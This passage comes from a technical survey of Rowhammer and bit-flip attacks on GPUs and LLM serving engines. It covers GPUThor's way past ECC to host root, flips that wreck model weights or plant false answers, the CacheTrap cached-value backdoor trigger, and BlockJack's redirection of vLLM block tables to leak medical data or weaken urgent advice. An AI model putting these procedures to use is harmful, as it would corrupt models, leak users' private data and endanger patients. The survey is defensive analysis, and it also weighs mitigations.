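How dangerous these are depends on how much data each check code covers, and NVIDIA doesn't publish its design. GPUThor assumes that each 16 bytes of data has one byte of check bits, which can correct all single flips and detect all double flips, like the small code above. It bases this partly on earlier research and partly on which flips the hardware corrected. The assumption can't be exactly right, because a code with those properties and eight check bits can protect at most 120 data bits, and 16 bytes contain 128. Either the check bytes work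 together in some way, or the hardware also misses some double flips. The counts of double and triple flips above depend on the assumed layout, but the results with ECC switched on don't, because they were observed directly.

The researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000 because their cloud provider didn't allow it on the other cards. They caused 94 detected uncorrectable errors in four memory banks, about one per hour of hammering. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, so an attacker can repeatedly take the GPU out of service even if they gain nothing else. The researchers estimate one such error every 20 minutes on the A5000, but they didn't measure this.

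### Taking over an ECC-protected card

GPUThor's developers found two ways to get from these errors to control of the host.

One attack uses a triple flip. Like the small code, the A6000 reported a corrected error, changed a fourth bit and let the program continue. If this happens in a page-table entry, the attacker can proceed as in GPUBreach. The researchers gained root access this way with both ECC and the IOMMU switched on. They found only one triple flip in the four banks, though it happened to be in a usable position.

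Double flips are far more common. The hardware detects them but doesn't stop the GPU at once. For about 10 milliseconds after the error, programs on the card keep running and can use the corrupted data, including a corrupted page-table entry. The attacker can't allocate more memory by then, so they have to predict where the corrupted entry will point and put a page table there beforehand. The remaining steps took less than a millisecond. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable. This version of the attack worked only with the IOMMU off, because the longer route through the driver's message buffers is hard to fit into 10 milliseconds.

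Preparing the attack is slow. After a detected uncorrectable error, the card replaces the damaged row with a spare at the next reset, and the attacker loses the weak spot. To avoid this, the researchers looked for flips one at a time, so that ECC corrected each one and the card did not replace the row. This took about four days on the A6000, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. The attack also assumes that nobody else is using the card, because other programs would make the memory layout harder to predict. GPUThor therefore shows that a program without privileges can take over the machine it runs on despite ECC, but not that one tenant can do so on a busy shared GPU.

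### Which GPUs are affected

These studies produced flips only on GDDR6 workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, introduced in 2020. GPUThor says that its attack worked on every Ampere card with GDDR6 that the researchers tested, but its appendix lists no flips on the A10, an Ampere server card that also uses GDDR6 according to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research. The appendix also reports no flips on the newer Ada cards, and Hu and colleagues found none on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards.

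These negative results are only limited evidence that the cards resist Rowhammer. For most of the cards, GPUThor hammered one gigabyte of memory with its patterns for the A4000 to A6000, and a card with different countermeasures may need different patterns. GDDR6 itself seemed fairly resistant in 2025, when the best attack found eight bit flips.

Large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks its chips on top of one another. GPUThor tested HBM only on an A30, which has the older HBM2, and found no bit flips. But GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations.

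HBM3 and GDDR7, which are newer types of GPU memory, also correct errors inside the memory chip, so fewer flips become visible. GPUThor predicts that multiple flips could still get through, because a recent attack overcame similar protection in DDR5 memory for CPUs. This is reasonable, but GPUThor doesn't demonstrate it on a GPU. GPUs from the A100 onwards can often confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which should make it harder for an attacker to stop other tenants' work. Confining errors doesn't help against a triple flip that the hardware mistakes for a single one.

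NVIDIA published a new security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. According to OSG's summary, the notice advises users to switch on ECC wherever the card supports it but not rely on it alone, make sure the IOMMU is active, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares GPUs, and use data-centre products where security matters most. The last recommendation fits the test results so far, though few of those tests covered data-centre products.

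NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. This matches the evidence for double flips but is too optimistic for triple flips, unless NVIDIA has since fixed the driver flaws that GPUBreach used.

### What would help

Switching on ECC is worthwhile despite GPUThor. On the A6000 it lengthened the attack from about a minute to four days, and it stops the earlier attacks entirely. A stronger code that reliably detected three or four flips in the same 16 bytes would leave an attacker very few undetected errors to exploit. On the A5000, GPUThor caused about 94,000 flips, 306 double flips and two triple flips, so each additional flip in the same 16 bytes was more than a hundred times rarer. A stronger code would need more memory and bandwidth, and an attacker could still stop the card by causing errors that the code detects but can't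 repair.

The hardware could protect page tables by storing a keyed check value with each group of entries, like the codes that protect messages between machines. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't arrange bit flips that pass the check. Lin and colleagues argue that this would stop GPUBreach completely. It would not protect weights or cached text unless the hardware also covered those. Stopping the GPU immediately after an uncorrectable error would close the 10-millisecond gap, but it would not prevent attacks that use triple flips.

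Other defences try to prevent the flips. With per-row activation counting, the memory chip counts activations separately for every row. When a count gets too high, the chip makes the controller pause while it refreshes the neighbouring rows. Decoys don't work against this because they can't displace the row being hammered from a tracker that has room for every row. Refresh management is simpler and counts activations for a whole bank. When that count gets high, the controller gives the chip extra time for refreshes. The chip still has to identify which rows need refreshing, so decoys might still work.

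Both methods need support in the hardware, so they can't protect cards that are already in use. Adoption has also been slow. Hu and colleagues note that the GDDR6 and DDR5 standards include refresh management, but that studies of CPUs with DDR5 found their memory controllers didn't use it. GPUThor's developers suspect that some chips with GDDR6X, a faster variant of GDDR6, do use it, which may be one reason their attack failed there. Little is known about how much these methods would slow a GPU.

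Operators can already monitor for Rowhammer with NVIDIA's tools, which count the errors that ECC corrects. A long search for bit flips causes many such errors. With ECC off, GPUThor caused about 600 flips an hour on the A6000, while a healthy card presumably reports very few errors. The counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors, but by then an operator would have had hours to notice. The final attack takes less than two minutes, so operators have to detect the search that precedes it. A patient attacker could make that harder by hammering more slowly, or by renting the card, finding its weak spots and coming back later.

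The driver could also store page tables where no program's data can be next to them. This is difficult because the physical order of the rows differs from the order of their addresses. Hu and colleagues found that rows numbered up to 15 apart could disturb each other, so a gap of one or two rows would not be enough. Placing the tables at random would make the attacker's predictions less reliable. GPUBreach also mentions switching off unified memory, which moves data automatically between GPU and host and which its attack needs. That would slow or break some applications, and GDDRHammer got page tables into position without unified memory.

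The host driver should check every value it receives from the GPU. This ordinary software fix would block the route GPUBreach took past the IOMMU, but it would not protect data on the GPU itself.

For most LLM providers, the most effective measure is to keep others from running programs on their inference GPUs, since prompts alone can't hammer memory. The risk is greater for cloud companies that divide one card among several customers' containers. GPUBreach worked while other programs took turns on the same GPU, and its developers don't know whether NVIDIA's stricter ways of partitioning a card would stop it. Giving each customer a whole card protects customers from one another's hammering, but a customer's own program may still be able to take over the host. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the serving engine on a provider's private GPU could likewise use Rowhammer to go from controlling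 one restricted process to controlling the whole machine.

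## Bit flips in model weights and cached values

An attacker who can flip bits in GPU memory can do harm without taking over the machine, by corrupting the model's weights or the keys and values in the KV cache. The harm depends first on which bit of a number flips.

### What one flip does to a number

Many LLMs keep both weights and cached values in BF16, a format with 16 bits per number. Bit 15, on the far left, gives the sign. Bits 14 to 7 hold an exponent E, and bits 6 to 0 hold a fraction M, called the mantissa. Except at the extremes of E, the stored number is

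(−1)^sign × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M / 128)

For 0.5, the sign bit is 0, E is 126 and M is 0. The table shows what some single flips do to it.

| Flipped bit | Bits afterwards | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| 0, lowest mantissa bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | about 0.504 |
| 6, top mantissa bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| 7, lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
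| 13, second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| 14, top exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 15, sign | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |

Flipping any one of fifteen of the sixteen bits in a 16-bit floating-point 0.5 leaves a number between −0.5 and 1. A layer of the model adds up thousands of products, so a change of that size usually has little effect on the sum. Flipping the remaining bit, the top exponent bit, turns 0.5 into a number so large that it dominates the sum. That bit is 0 in any number with magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all weights, so roughly one random flip in sixteen has this effect.

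GPUHammer's real bit flips fit this explanation. The two that ruined image-recognition models hit the top exponent bit of weights stored in FP16, a similar format with a shorter exponent. Two others hit the mantissa and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even in the worst result after Lin and colleagues tried each flip at up to 50 places.

Many operators save memory by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) with a shared scale that converts them back to real values. A bit flip can't take such an integer outside the range from −128 to 127, which limits the error. That limit doesn't apply to the few small tensors that a quantized model usually keeps at higher precision, such as the weights that normalise each layer's input. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty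 and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in four LLMs with 8-bit weights. Up to 64 flips at random positions reduced a model to guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in at most 12.5 percent of runs. When all the flips fell in the high-precision tensors, which hold less than 0.04 percent of the bits, this happened in at least 81.5 percent of runs.

### Finding the weights that matter

An attacker who has a copy of the model can do far better than chance. The usual starting point is the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the model's error, or loss, rises as that weight changes. If a weight has gradient g and a flip changes it by Δw, the loss changes by roughly

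ΔL ≈ g × Δw

The gradient-based approximation is accurate only for small changes, and a bit flip can change a value by a large amount. Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist flips, then test each one on their own copy of the model.

*BitFlipScope* (2025) reviews two earlier methods of searching for damaging bit flips. Progressive Bit Search ranked bits by gradient and needed 13 flips to reduce an image model's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent. GenBFA identified the most sensitive layer, then searched it for the most vulnerable weights. Three flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3 percent to zero.

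*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reduces the number of bit flips needed to one. It considers only flips that leave a weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, because a huge value can crash the computation and is easy to spot. It scores each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change that a permitted flip can make. For a weight of 0.5 in a layer that ranges from −1 to 1, flipping the top exponent bit is ruled out, and flipping the sign makes the largest permitted change, which is 1.

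Scoring every weight this way would take too long. No permitted change can be larger than the layer's range, so the search goes through each layer's weights from the steepest gradient down and stops once gradient times range falls below the hundredth-best score so far. For Qwen3-14B, this left 15,569 of 14.8 billion weights to score. The attacker then tries the hundred highest-scoring flips on test questions. The whole search took about 18 minutes on one A100.

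In tests on seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, SBFA reduced each model's accuracy to zero with a single bit flip in BF16, both on MMLU and on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Guessing would score 25 and 50 percent, respectively, so the models had apparently stopped giving usable answers. When the search was restricted to 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the others took up to seven.

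A flip that leaves an ordinary-looking weight can thus be as destructive as one that produces 10^38, if it hits one of the few weights the model depends on heavily. In Llama 3.1 8B, flipping any one of at least 52 bits could ruin the MMLU score. Many of these bits were in a single matrix near the start of the model, but the researchers still found 18 elsewhere when they excluded that matrix, so protecting it alone would not be enough.

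### Planting a false answer

Operators would soon notice a model that scores zero. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) looked for bit flips that make a model answer a chosen question falsely but otherwise behave normally. A flip scores higher the more likely it makes the false answer, and lower the more it reduces accuracy on unrelated questions. For example, a flip that cut the loss on the false answer by 40 percent and accuracy by 5 percent would score 0.35. The search picks one flip, applies it and starts again.

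The attack targeted two questions: who was the first president of the United States, and which mountain is the highest. Planting both false answers took three or four flips in Qwen3-8B, seven in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and thirteen or fourteen in Llama 3.1 8B. A false answer takes fewer flips to plant if it is already slightly plausible to the model. One flip was enough to make Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first president, but it took eight to make it answer Sakiko, an unrelated Japanese name.

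Guo and colleagues describe the side effects as minor, which seems too generous. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the attacked models scored 36 to 52 percent. The comparison includes no scores from before the attack, but the same three models scored 61 to 73 percent after an earlier attack with 50 flips. Some side effects are hard to avoid because the flips were in the final layer, where each weight affects the score of one particular token in every answer the model writes.

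Flips can also weaken a model's safety training.

The search ran on GPUs, but the Rowhammer experiment used ordinary computer memory. The test machine had 8 gigabytes of it, and the smallest of the three models takes about 16 gigabytes in BF16, so the experiment is very unlikely to have been a complete attack on a running BF16 model.

### Rearranging the weights before delivery

Someone with physical access to a device can cause faults with an electromagnetic pulse. However, a pulse affects only a small area of memory, and a model's most sensitive bits are normally scattered. In *RegionAlign*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) consider a dishonest supplier who gathers those bits in one place before handing the model over.

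The supplier can do this without changing what the model computes. A feed-forward layer's output is a sum over hidden units, so their order doesn't matter. If the supplier swaps two units' weights in both the matrix before them and the matrix after them, the output stays the same apart from rounding. The rearranged models scored within 1.12 points of the originals on MMLU, so an ordinary acceptance test would not detect the change.

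The tests covered six language models and three models that also accept images, all in INT8. In each model, they targeted twelve regions of 4,096 weights, with up to 16 flips per region. In the most favourable region, a single flip raised StableLM2-1.6B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 11.53 to 68.29. Four flips cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score from 59 to 29 percent. The same number of flips in the same region had almost no effect on the original layout.

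Most of the damaging flips hit the top bit of a weight near zero. Such a flip changes an 8-bit weight of 2 to −126, but the weight's actual value depends on the scale of its row. In StableLM2's original layout, the region held a row whose largest weight was 0.11, so the flipped weight would be about −0.11. The rearrangement moved a row there whose largest weight was 1.10, so the same flip produces a weight of about −1.09.

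Such strong results were rare. Only 15 of the 216 combinations of model, task and region crossed the researchers' threshold for success when neither the original nor a random layout did.

These flips were all simulated. Wang and colleagues also aimed electromagnetic pulses at an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer for robots, while it held Qwen2.5-1.5B. Twelve of 2,500 attempts changed stored weights, but none hit the 4-kilobyte target, which is unsurprising because the target is less than one part in 300,000 of the model. Each pulse that changed any weights changed between 8 and 112 of them at once, whereas the simulation flipped individually chosen bits.

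### Flips in a shared cache block

A bit flip in a weight affects every request, whereas a flip in the KV cache affects only the requests that read the corrupted entry. With prefix caching, that can still be many requests, because all requests with the same prefix read a single physical copy.

In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured the effect of a bit flip in a shared KV-cache block. They ran Qwen3-8B on vLLM with a shared prefix that filled six blocks, and used software to flip one bit of a randomly chosen cached value. They turned off random sampling so that the flip was the only possible cause of a changed answer. They tested all 16 bit positions, with 150 trials for each.

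At 13 of the 16 bit positions, the answers almost always remained coherent, although many changed. In one answer, "Helium" became "Oxygen" in a list of example atoms. Even flipping the lowest mantissa bit, which changes a number by less than one percent, altered 20 percent of the answers. Flipping the sign bit altered 46 percent, and flipping the top exponent bit altered 92 percent.

The three remaining positions were the top three exponent bits. Flips there made the model repeat itself or write nonsense in 127 of 150 trials for bit 14 and in 24 of 150 for each of bits 13 and 12. Cached values of 2 or more would explain this pattern if they made up roughly one in six of the cached values. Bit 14, the top exponent bit, is already 1 in such values, so flipping it shrinks them almost to zero, but flipping bit 13 or 12 makes them enormous.

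In another 120 trials, requests with a different prefix produced exactly the same output as before. In 240 runs with two models, 100 requests in a row used each corrupted block. The outputs of the last requests were as likely to change as those of the first, and vLLM never evicted the block.

### How many changed answers are wrong

A changed answer may be as good as the original. Changing only which other requests are in the batch can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and doing so altered 11 percent of answers to one set of programming problems.

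A November follow-up by Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, counted how many correct answers became wrong after bit flips. They flipped the top mantissa bit and the sign bit at 30 random places each, again in software and on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the results for the mantissa bit, and those for the sign bit were nearly the same.

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Changed answers that were wrong | Correct answers that became wrong |
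| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 2.3% | 0.29% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 0.53% | 59% | 0.31% |

A changed program often still works because a program can be correct in many ways, but a quiz answer is only a few words long, so any change probably makes it wrong. The 59 percent is somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected some acceptable wordings. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they got 47 percent. On MMLU-Pro, changing the batch without any flip made 1.5 percent of the answers wrong, and nearly half of the failures after a flip were answers that never reached the required closing tag, which a simple format check would catch.

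Failures were concentrated on questions that the model already answered unreliably. When the model answered each TriviaQA question 16 times without a flip, it gave at least one wrong answer on 11 percent of the questions. All the TriviaQA failures occurred on these questions. An operator who saw such a failure would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

The prefix also included an instruction to refuse medical questions. With 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, the model refused but then made a medical claim, though only on two of the test requests.

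This attacker has little control over which users get wrong answers or what those answers contain. Yamamoto and Matsuura still raised their severity score for the flaw from 1.8 to 5.3 out of 10, mostly because a flip in the top exponent bit can make every answer to a prompt with that prefix useless.

### A cached flip as a trigger

An attacker can also choose the model's answer by flipping the right bit. *CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky et al., 2025) uses a bit flip to trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can switch on. The attack flips one bit in the cached value of the prompt's last token while the model is processing the request. Defenders can look for the altered weights and the secret prompt phrase that a conventional backdoor needs, but CacheTrap leaves no trace in the weights or the prompt after the request ends.

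The attacker prepares on a public model, first finding the layers that most change the spread of the numbers passing through them. In those layers, they look for positions in the value vectors that hold large numbers regardless of the text. They then flip a bit at each candidate position and record which answer the model gives. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a flip at position 32 of one attention head in the first layer made the model choose the first option, and a flip at position 92 made it choose the second. Presumably the enlarged number outweighs the question's influence on the answer.

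Across five models and four classification tasks, the attack made the model give the attacker's chosen answer at least 97 percent of the time. The attacker doesn't need the victim model's weights or training data, but the victims in these tests were fine-tuned versions of the same public models that the attacker had studied. The results are therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a model that shares only its architecture with a public one. Each task also had only four to six possible answers, and forcing one of them is much easier than making a model write a particular text.

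Al Nahian and colleagues report carrying out the complete attack on an RTX A6000 with Rowhammer. Processing a 512-token prompt took 226 milliseconds and a flip took 23 to 32 milliseconds, so there was enough time to flip a bit during processing. But their description of the flip is inconsistent. They say they flipped bit 15 of an FP16 number and call it the top exponent bit, although bit 15 is the sign and the top exponent bit is bit 14. The only flip they describe reproducing was in the lowest bit of byte 135, which would be a mantissa bit. Until someone clears this up, the simulated results are the more reliable part of the paper.

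### How long a flip lasts

Refreshing memory doesn't undo a flip, because the chip rewrites the stored value, including any error. A flipped weight therefore stays wrong until something writes the correct value back. This normally happens only when the operator reloads the model, which could be weeks later on a stable server.

A flip in a cached block lasts until the engine evicts the block and reuses the space. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite traffic records from a large provider in which 99 percent of blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, but blocks with system prompts stayed in use for up to 20 hours. If 10,000 requests read a corrupted block in that time, and the model would otherwise have answered them all correctly, it would get about 380 wrong at the MMLU-Pro rate. CacheTrap's flip lasts for a single request, so the attacker has to hit the right place again for each new victim.

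Bit flips that last for less time are harder to investigate. An operator can compare suspect weights with the original file, but can't examine the contents of a cache block after it has been evicted.

### Hitting the right bit in real memory

Most of these results assume that the attacker can flip any bit they choose. The table separates what each study simulated from what it did physically.

| Attack | Flips | What the attacker needs to know | How the researchers made the flips |
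| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBFA | usually 1 | all the weights | software |
| TFL | 3 to 14 | all the weights | software search, Rowhammer on CPU memory |
| RegionAlign | up to 16 | all the weights | software; physical pulses missed the target |
| Shared cache block | 1 | that the prefix is cached | software |
| CacheTrap | 1 per request | the architecture and a related public model | software; Rowhammer on a GPU, details unclear |

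In real memory, only certain weak cells flip, and each usually flips in one direction. Of GPUHammer's eight flips, six went from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. Turning 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38 requires a flip from 0 to 1, so a cell that only flips from 1 to 0 cannot cause that change. None of the eight flips could reach the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number. Where ECC is on, it also corrects any single flip.

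The attacker can't move a weak cell, but may be able to move the model's data onto it. A 4-kilobyte page contains 32,768 bits, and a weak cell helps only if it has the same position within its page as the bit the attacker wants to flip. If the attacker can place any page of weights on any tested page of memory, the expected number of matches per gigabyte is the number of weak cells divided by 32,768. For the A6000, the flip rates reported for the three attacks below give very different prospects:

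- GPUHammer, with 16 flips per gigabyte: about one chance in 2,000
- GDDRHammer, with 758: about 2 percent
- GPUThor, with 114,000: between three and four matches

If half the cells flip in the wrong direction, these figures fall by half. They also depend on how finely the attacker can place the data. The memory allocator in the GPUHammer experiment worked in steps of 256 bytes, which makes a match easier than it would be with larger pages.

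Having many targets to choose from helps. With 52 suitable bits, as in Llama 3.1 8B, an attacker could expect about one match per gigabyte even at GDDRHammer's rate. Needing several exact flips makes the attack much harder. Abumandour and colleagues estimate the chance of landing r exact bits, each on its own page, as roughly

P ≈ (m × p / r)^r

where m is the number of tested pages, p is the chance that a given cell is weak, and m × p is small. One gigabyte has 262,144 pages. If one cell in 100 million is weak, a single exact bit has a chance of 0.26 percent, and three exact bits have a chance of less than one in a billion. GPUThor's rate is over a thousand times higher, so the attacker would have a realistic chance of landing three flips. Planting TFL's false answers in Llama takes 13 or 14, which would probably require testing many gigabytes first.

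Abumandour and colleagues avoid the problem by not targeting specific bits. Their attack, CoarseHammer, accepts a flip anywhere in the small high-precision tensors, so the attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its weights. They carried it out on a real server whose ordinary DDR4 memory had about 37 weak cells per million, nearly three times GPUThor's rate on the A6000. While the victim program was loading its model, the attacker caused these tensors to be placed on 32 pages with known weak cells. About 125 to 130 bits flipped each time, and the median MMLU score of all four LLMs fell to 25 percent, the level of guessing. Rowhammer is therefore a realistic way to wreck a model if the machine's CPU memory is vulnerable and the attacker is already running a program there when the model loads.

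Nobody has shown a physical bit flip in a long-lived shared cache block. An attacker might not have to target a particular bit if any change is enough. The six blocks in Yamamoto and Matsuura's test take up about 13.5 megabytes and would contain around ten weak cells at the rate GDDRHammer found. But the attacker also has to control memory rows next to the blocks, and vLLM reserves its whole cache as one large buffer, so most of the neighbouring rows probably belong to vLLM itself.

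Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and proposed a patch that checks cached blocks for changes. The maintainers declined it because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. That judgement is fair for a provider that runs only its own programs on its inference GPUs, but less convincing for one that rents out shares of a GDDR6 card with ECC switched off.

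## Faults in block tables and compiled serving code

A flipped bit in a weight or a cached value makes the model calculate with a wrong number. The serving engine also holds data that it uses only to determine where to read or which step to run next. A flipped bit in this data can make the engine read from the wrong place or run the wrong step, even if every number in the model is correct.

### From block 5 to block 7

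Suppose Mallory asks a medical chatbot about flu while Bob asks it about his lung cancer. Part of Mallory's question occupies physical block 5 of the KV cache, and Bob's diagnosis occupies block 7. Mallory's row in the block table, which lists where her blocks are, contains a 5, or 101 in binary. If the middle bit flips, the entry becomes 111, which is 7. Whenever the model attends to that part of Mallory's question, it now reads Bob's keys and values instead.

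Block 7 exists and holds exactly what the model computed for Bob, so checks for implausible values or for changes inside cached blocks would find nothing wrong.

Only some bit flips change a block number into that of another block in the pool. vLLM stores each block number in 32 bits, but a pool of 512 blocks uses only the lowest nine. A single flip in those nine bits can turn 5 into 4, 7, 1, 13, 21, 37, 69, 133 or 261. A flip in any of the other 23 bits gives a number outside the pool, which would probably cause a crash or a garbled answer.

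### Leaking one answer and steering another

BlockJack, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, uses such flips either in the attacker's row, so that the attacker's answer draws on the victim's text, or in the victim's row, so that the victim's answer draws on text the attacker wrote.

The first experiments used software to change table entries on a vLLM server with an RTX 4090. In the flu example, the model told Mallory it was sorry to hear about her stage 2 lung cancer and discussed surgery and chemotherapy. Bob's answer stayed the same, so he would have had no sign of the leak.

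Changing a single entry disclosed the victim's diagnosis on all seven models tested, which came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families and had 1 to 9 billion parameters. The paper gives only a "yes" for each model, so this result doesn't show how often the attack would work. Success also depends on which block the attacker reaches. When Mallory's entry pointed to the standard formatting around Bob's question, her reply was only the word "I" and leaked nothing.

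The two blocks don't have to be at the same position in their requests. Cached keys encode each token's position, so a block from elsewhere in Bob's prompt has shifted positions, but the diagnosis still leaked in a test of this case.

The timing requirements are stricter. The engine uses the same table for writing and reading, so a flip that comes too early could make it store Mallory's text in Bob's block. Once Bob's text is in the cache and the engine has finished writing Mallory's prompt through the affected entry, a flip lets every later token in Mallory's answer draw on Bob's block.

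Wang and colleagues produced both effects on SGLang and on Sonar, an engine derived from vLLM, again by changing entries in software. SGLang's exposure depends on which attention code it runs. FlashAttention uses one entry to locate 16 tokens, so one change redirects them all. FlashInfer uses a separate entry for each token, and the disclosure test with it changed eight entries. Eight exact bit flips would be much harder to produce in real memory than one.

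### Less urgent medical advice

In the researchers' example of an altered answer, Bob reports crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats. The model normally tells him to get help immediately because he may be having a heart attack. Mallory has described mild chest pain that she attributes to food and stress. When a flip redirects Bob's entry to her block, the model tells Bob that food and stress may explain his pain and suggests a medical evaluation without urgency. The answer is still about chest pain, so he may not notice anything odd.

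To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues built 248 scenarios from real messages patients had sent to an online medical service. In each scenario, Mallory described a harmless version of Bob's complaint. They counted an altered answer as a "covert downgrade" when it recommended less urgent care than the original but still seemed to fit Bob's question. Five other language models judged the answers, and the table gives the lowest and highest rate that any judge found for each tested model.

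| Model answering the patient | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2% | 41.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 37.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.2% | 31.9% |

The judges disagreed a lot. For Llama-3.2-1B, one judge counted six times as many covert downgrades as another. In a test before the experiment, the judges each caught between 89.4 and 98.9 percent of answers written for a different patient. But that test didn't cover their urgency ratings, which the downgrade figures also depend on. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since every judge placed both Gemma models among the three most affected.

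The attack works best when both users have similar complaints. When Mallory wrote about a different complaint, the share of downgraded answers hardly changed, but the share that fitted Bob's question fell by 11 to 19 percentage points. When she described a somewhat more serious version of Bob's complaint, the share of downgraded answers fell by 8 to 13 points. A specialised service, such as a checker for heart symptoms, would therefore be a good target. Mallory still couldn't see Bob's question or his answer, so she wouldn't know whether the attack had worked.

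### Predicting which block a victim will get

A flip from 5 to 7 helps Mallory only if she can predict that Bob's text will be in block 7. A newly started vLLM server hands out blocks in order from block 1, so she can work out Bob's block numbers from the lengths of the requests. After the server has been running for a while, its queue of free blocks starts with recycled blocks in an unpredictable order, followed by never-used blocks that are still in order.

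Mallory can use up the recycled blocks by sending dummy requests. Let Z be the number of previously used blocks that are still occupied or hold text the engine could reuse. Among the never-used blocks, the one at position a in the queue, counting from zero, has the number

Z + a + 1

Suppose the server has used blocks 1 to 200, and 50 of them are still occupied. The other 150 are at the front of the queue. If Mallory's dummy requests take 150 blocks, Bob's first block is number 50 + 150 + 1 = 201. If she takes 170 to be safe, Bob gets block 221 by the same formula. However, she needs the exact number of occupied blocks, Z, which she can only estimate from the service's usual traffic, and an error of one gives her the wrong block.

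The method stops working once the server has used every block, which probably happens within minutes on a busy server. A server that restarts often would suit the attacker better. Some operators shut down idle engines and start a new one when a request arrives, which Wang and colleagues note is possible with KubeAI. An attacker could also get a fresh queue by triggering a bug that crashes the engine, such as the speculative-decoding flaw CVE-2026-54234.

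### The Rowhammer test

Wang and colleagues next produced the flips physically, on a machine with an ordinary desktop processor and 16 gigabytes of DDR4 memory. The machine ran the unmodified CPU version of vLLM 0.25.0 with Llama-3.2-1B. They ran 20 campaigns of up to 90 minutes each, ten aimed at disclosure and ten at alteration.

The researchers' search for weak memory cells recorded 667 flips, but only 41 were repeatable and in the part of a block number that they wanted to change. For each flip, they then had to arrange requests so that the right text was in the right block. Flips from 0 to 1 were easier to use because they raise the block number, and the attacker can add dummy requests until the engine assigns the higher number. A flip from 1 to 0 lowers the number, so it has to jump back past the request's own earlier blocks. Of the 70 flips that eventually hit their target, 68 went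 from 0 to 1.

The campaigns had 142 hammering windows, periods when the right bit flip would redirect a read. Hammering changed the entry to the planned number in 70 of them. The median window included about 15 seconds of hammering.

| | Disclosure | Alteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful campaigns | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Windows in which the entry changed as planned | 13 | 57 |
| Of these, windows in which the expected text appeared | 7 | 53 |

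Three disclosure campaigns ran out of time before finding a usable flip. Even after the right entry changed, disclosure succeeded in only about half of 13 attempts, too few to give a precise rate.

A real attack would be harder because the researchers used a kernel module, which requires administrator rights, to put the block table onto the weak memory. Another method they tried doesn't need those rights, but it worked in only 36 of 302 attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average, each taking several minutes, and would have to start again after every failure.

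The researchers also paused the engine while hammering, because its memory use slowed the hammering. An attacker normally can't pause someone else's engine. Slowing the engine might help, and larger models leave more time between reads of the table, but the researchers didn't test either possibility.

Nobody has carried out the whole attack on a GPU. vLLM's older model runner, the part of the engine that prepares and runs each pass, keeps the block table in the host's memory and copies it to the GPU, so hammering the host's memory could affect a GPU server that uses this runner. The newer runner keeps the table in GPU memory. According to vLLM's release notes, *v0.29.0* made the newer runner the default in September 2026 for all models except a few that still need the older one. To attack most current GPU servers, an attacker would have to hammer the GPU's own memory and get the table next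 to rows they control. An attacker who could do that might prefer to target the GPU's page tables, which give access to much more than one cached block.

An attacker could set a block number directly, without Rowhammer, if an engine with a block table had a software bug that allowed writing to its memory, like the one in llama.cpp's RPC server. Wang and colleagues also suspect that attackers could misdirect the records for prefix caching, for cache blocks stored outside the GPU and for transfers between prefill and decode machines, but they leave this for later work.

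### How compiled code directs the GPU

The CPU code that decides what the GPU runs is also stored in memory, where a bit flip can change it. In PyTorch's basic mode, the host's CPU sends operations to the GPU one by one, and preparing each takes time. Just-in-time (JIT) compilation reduces this work. When the model first runs, the compiler turns a sequence of operations into optimised GPU programs and stores them for reuse. It also records guards, the conditions under which those programs are valid, such as the shape of the input.

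On later runs, code on the CPU checks the guards and reuses a stored version if one fits. Otherwise it compiles a new version or falls back to a slower, more general method. It then prepares the inputs and sends the work to the GPU. vLLM uses this compiler by default.

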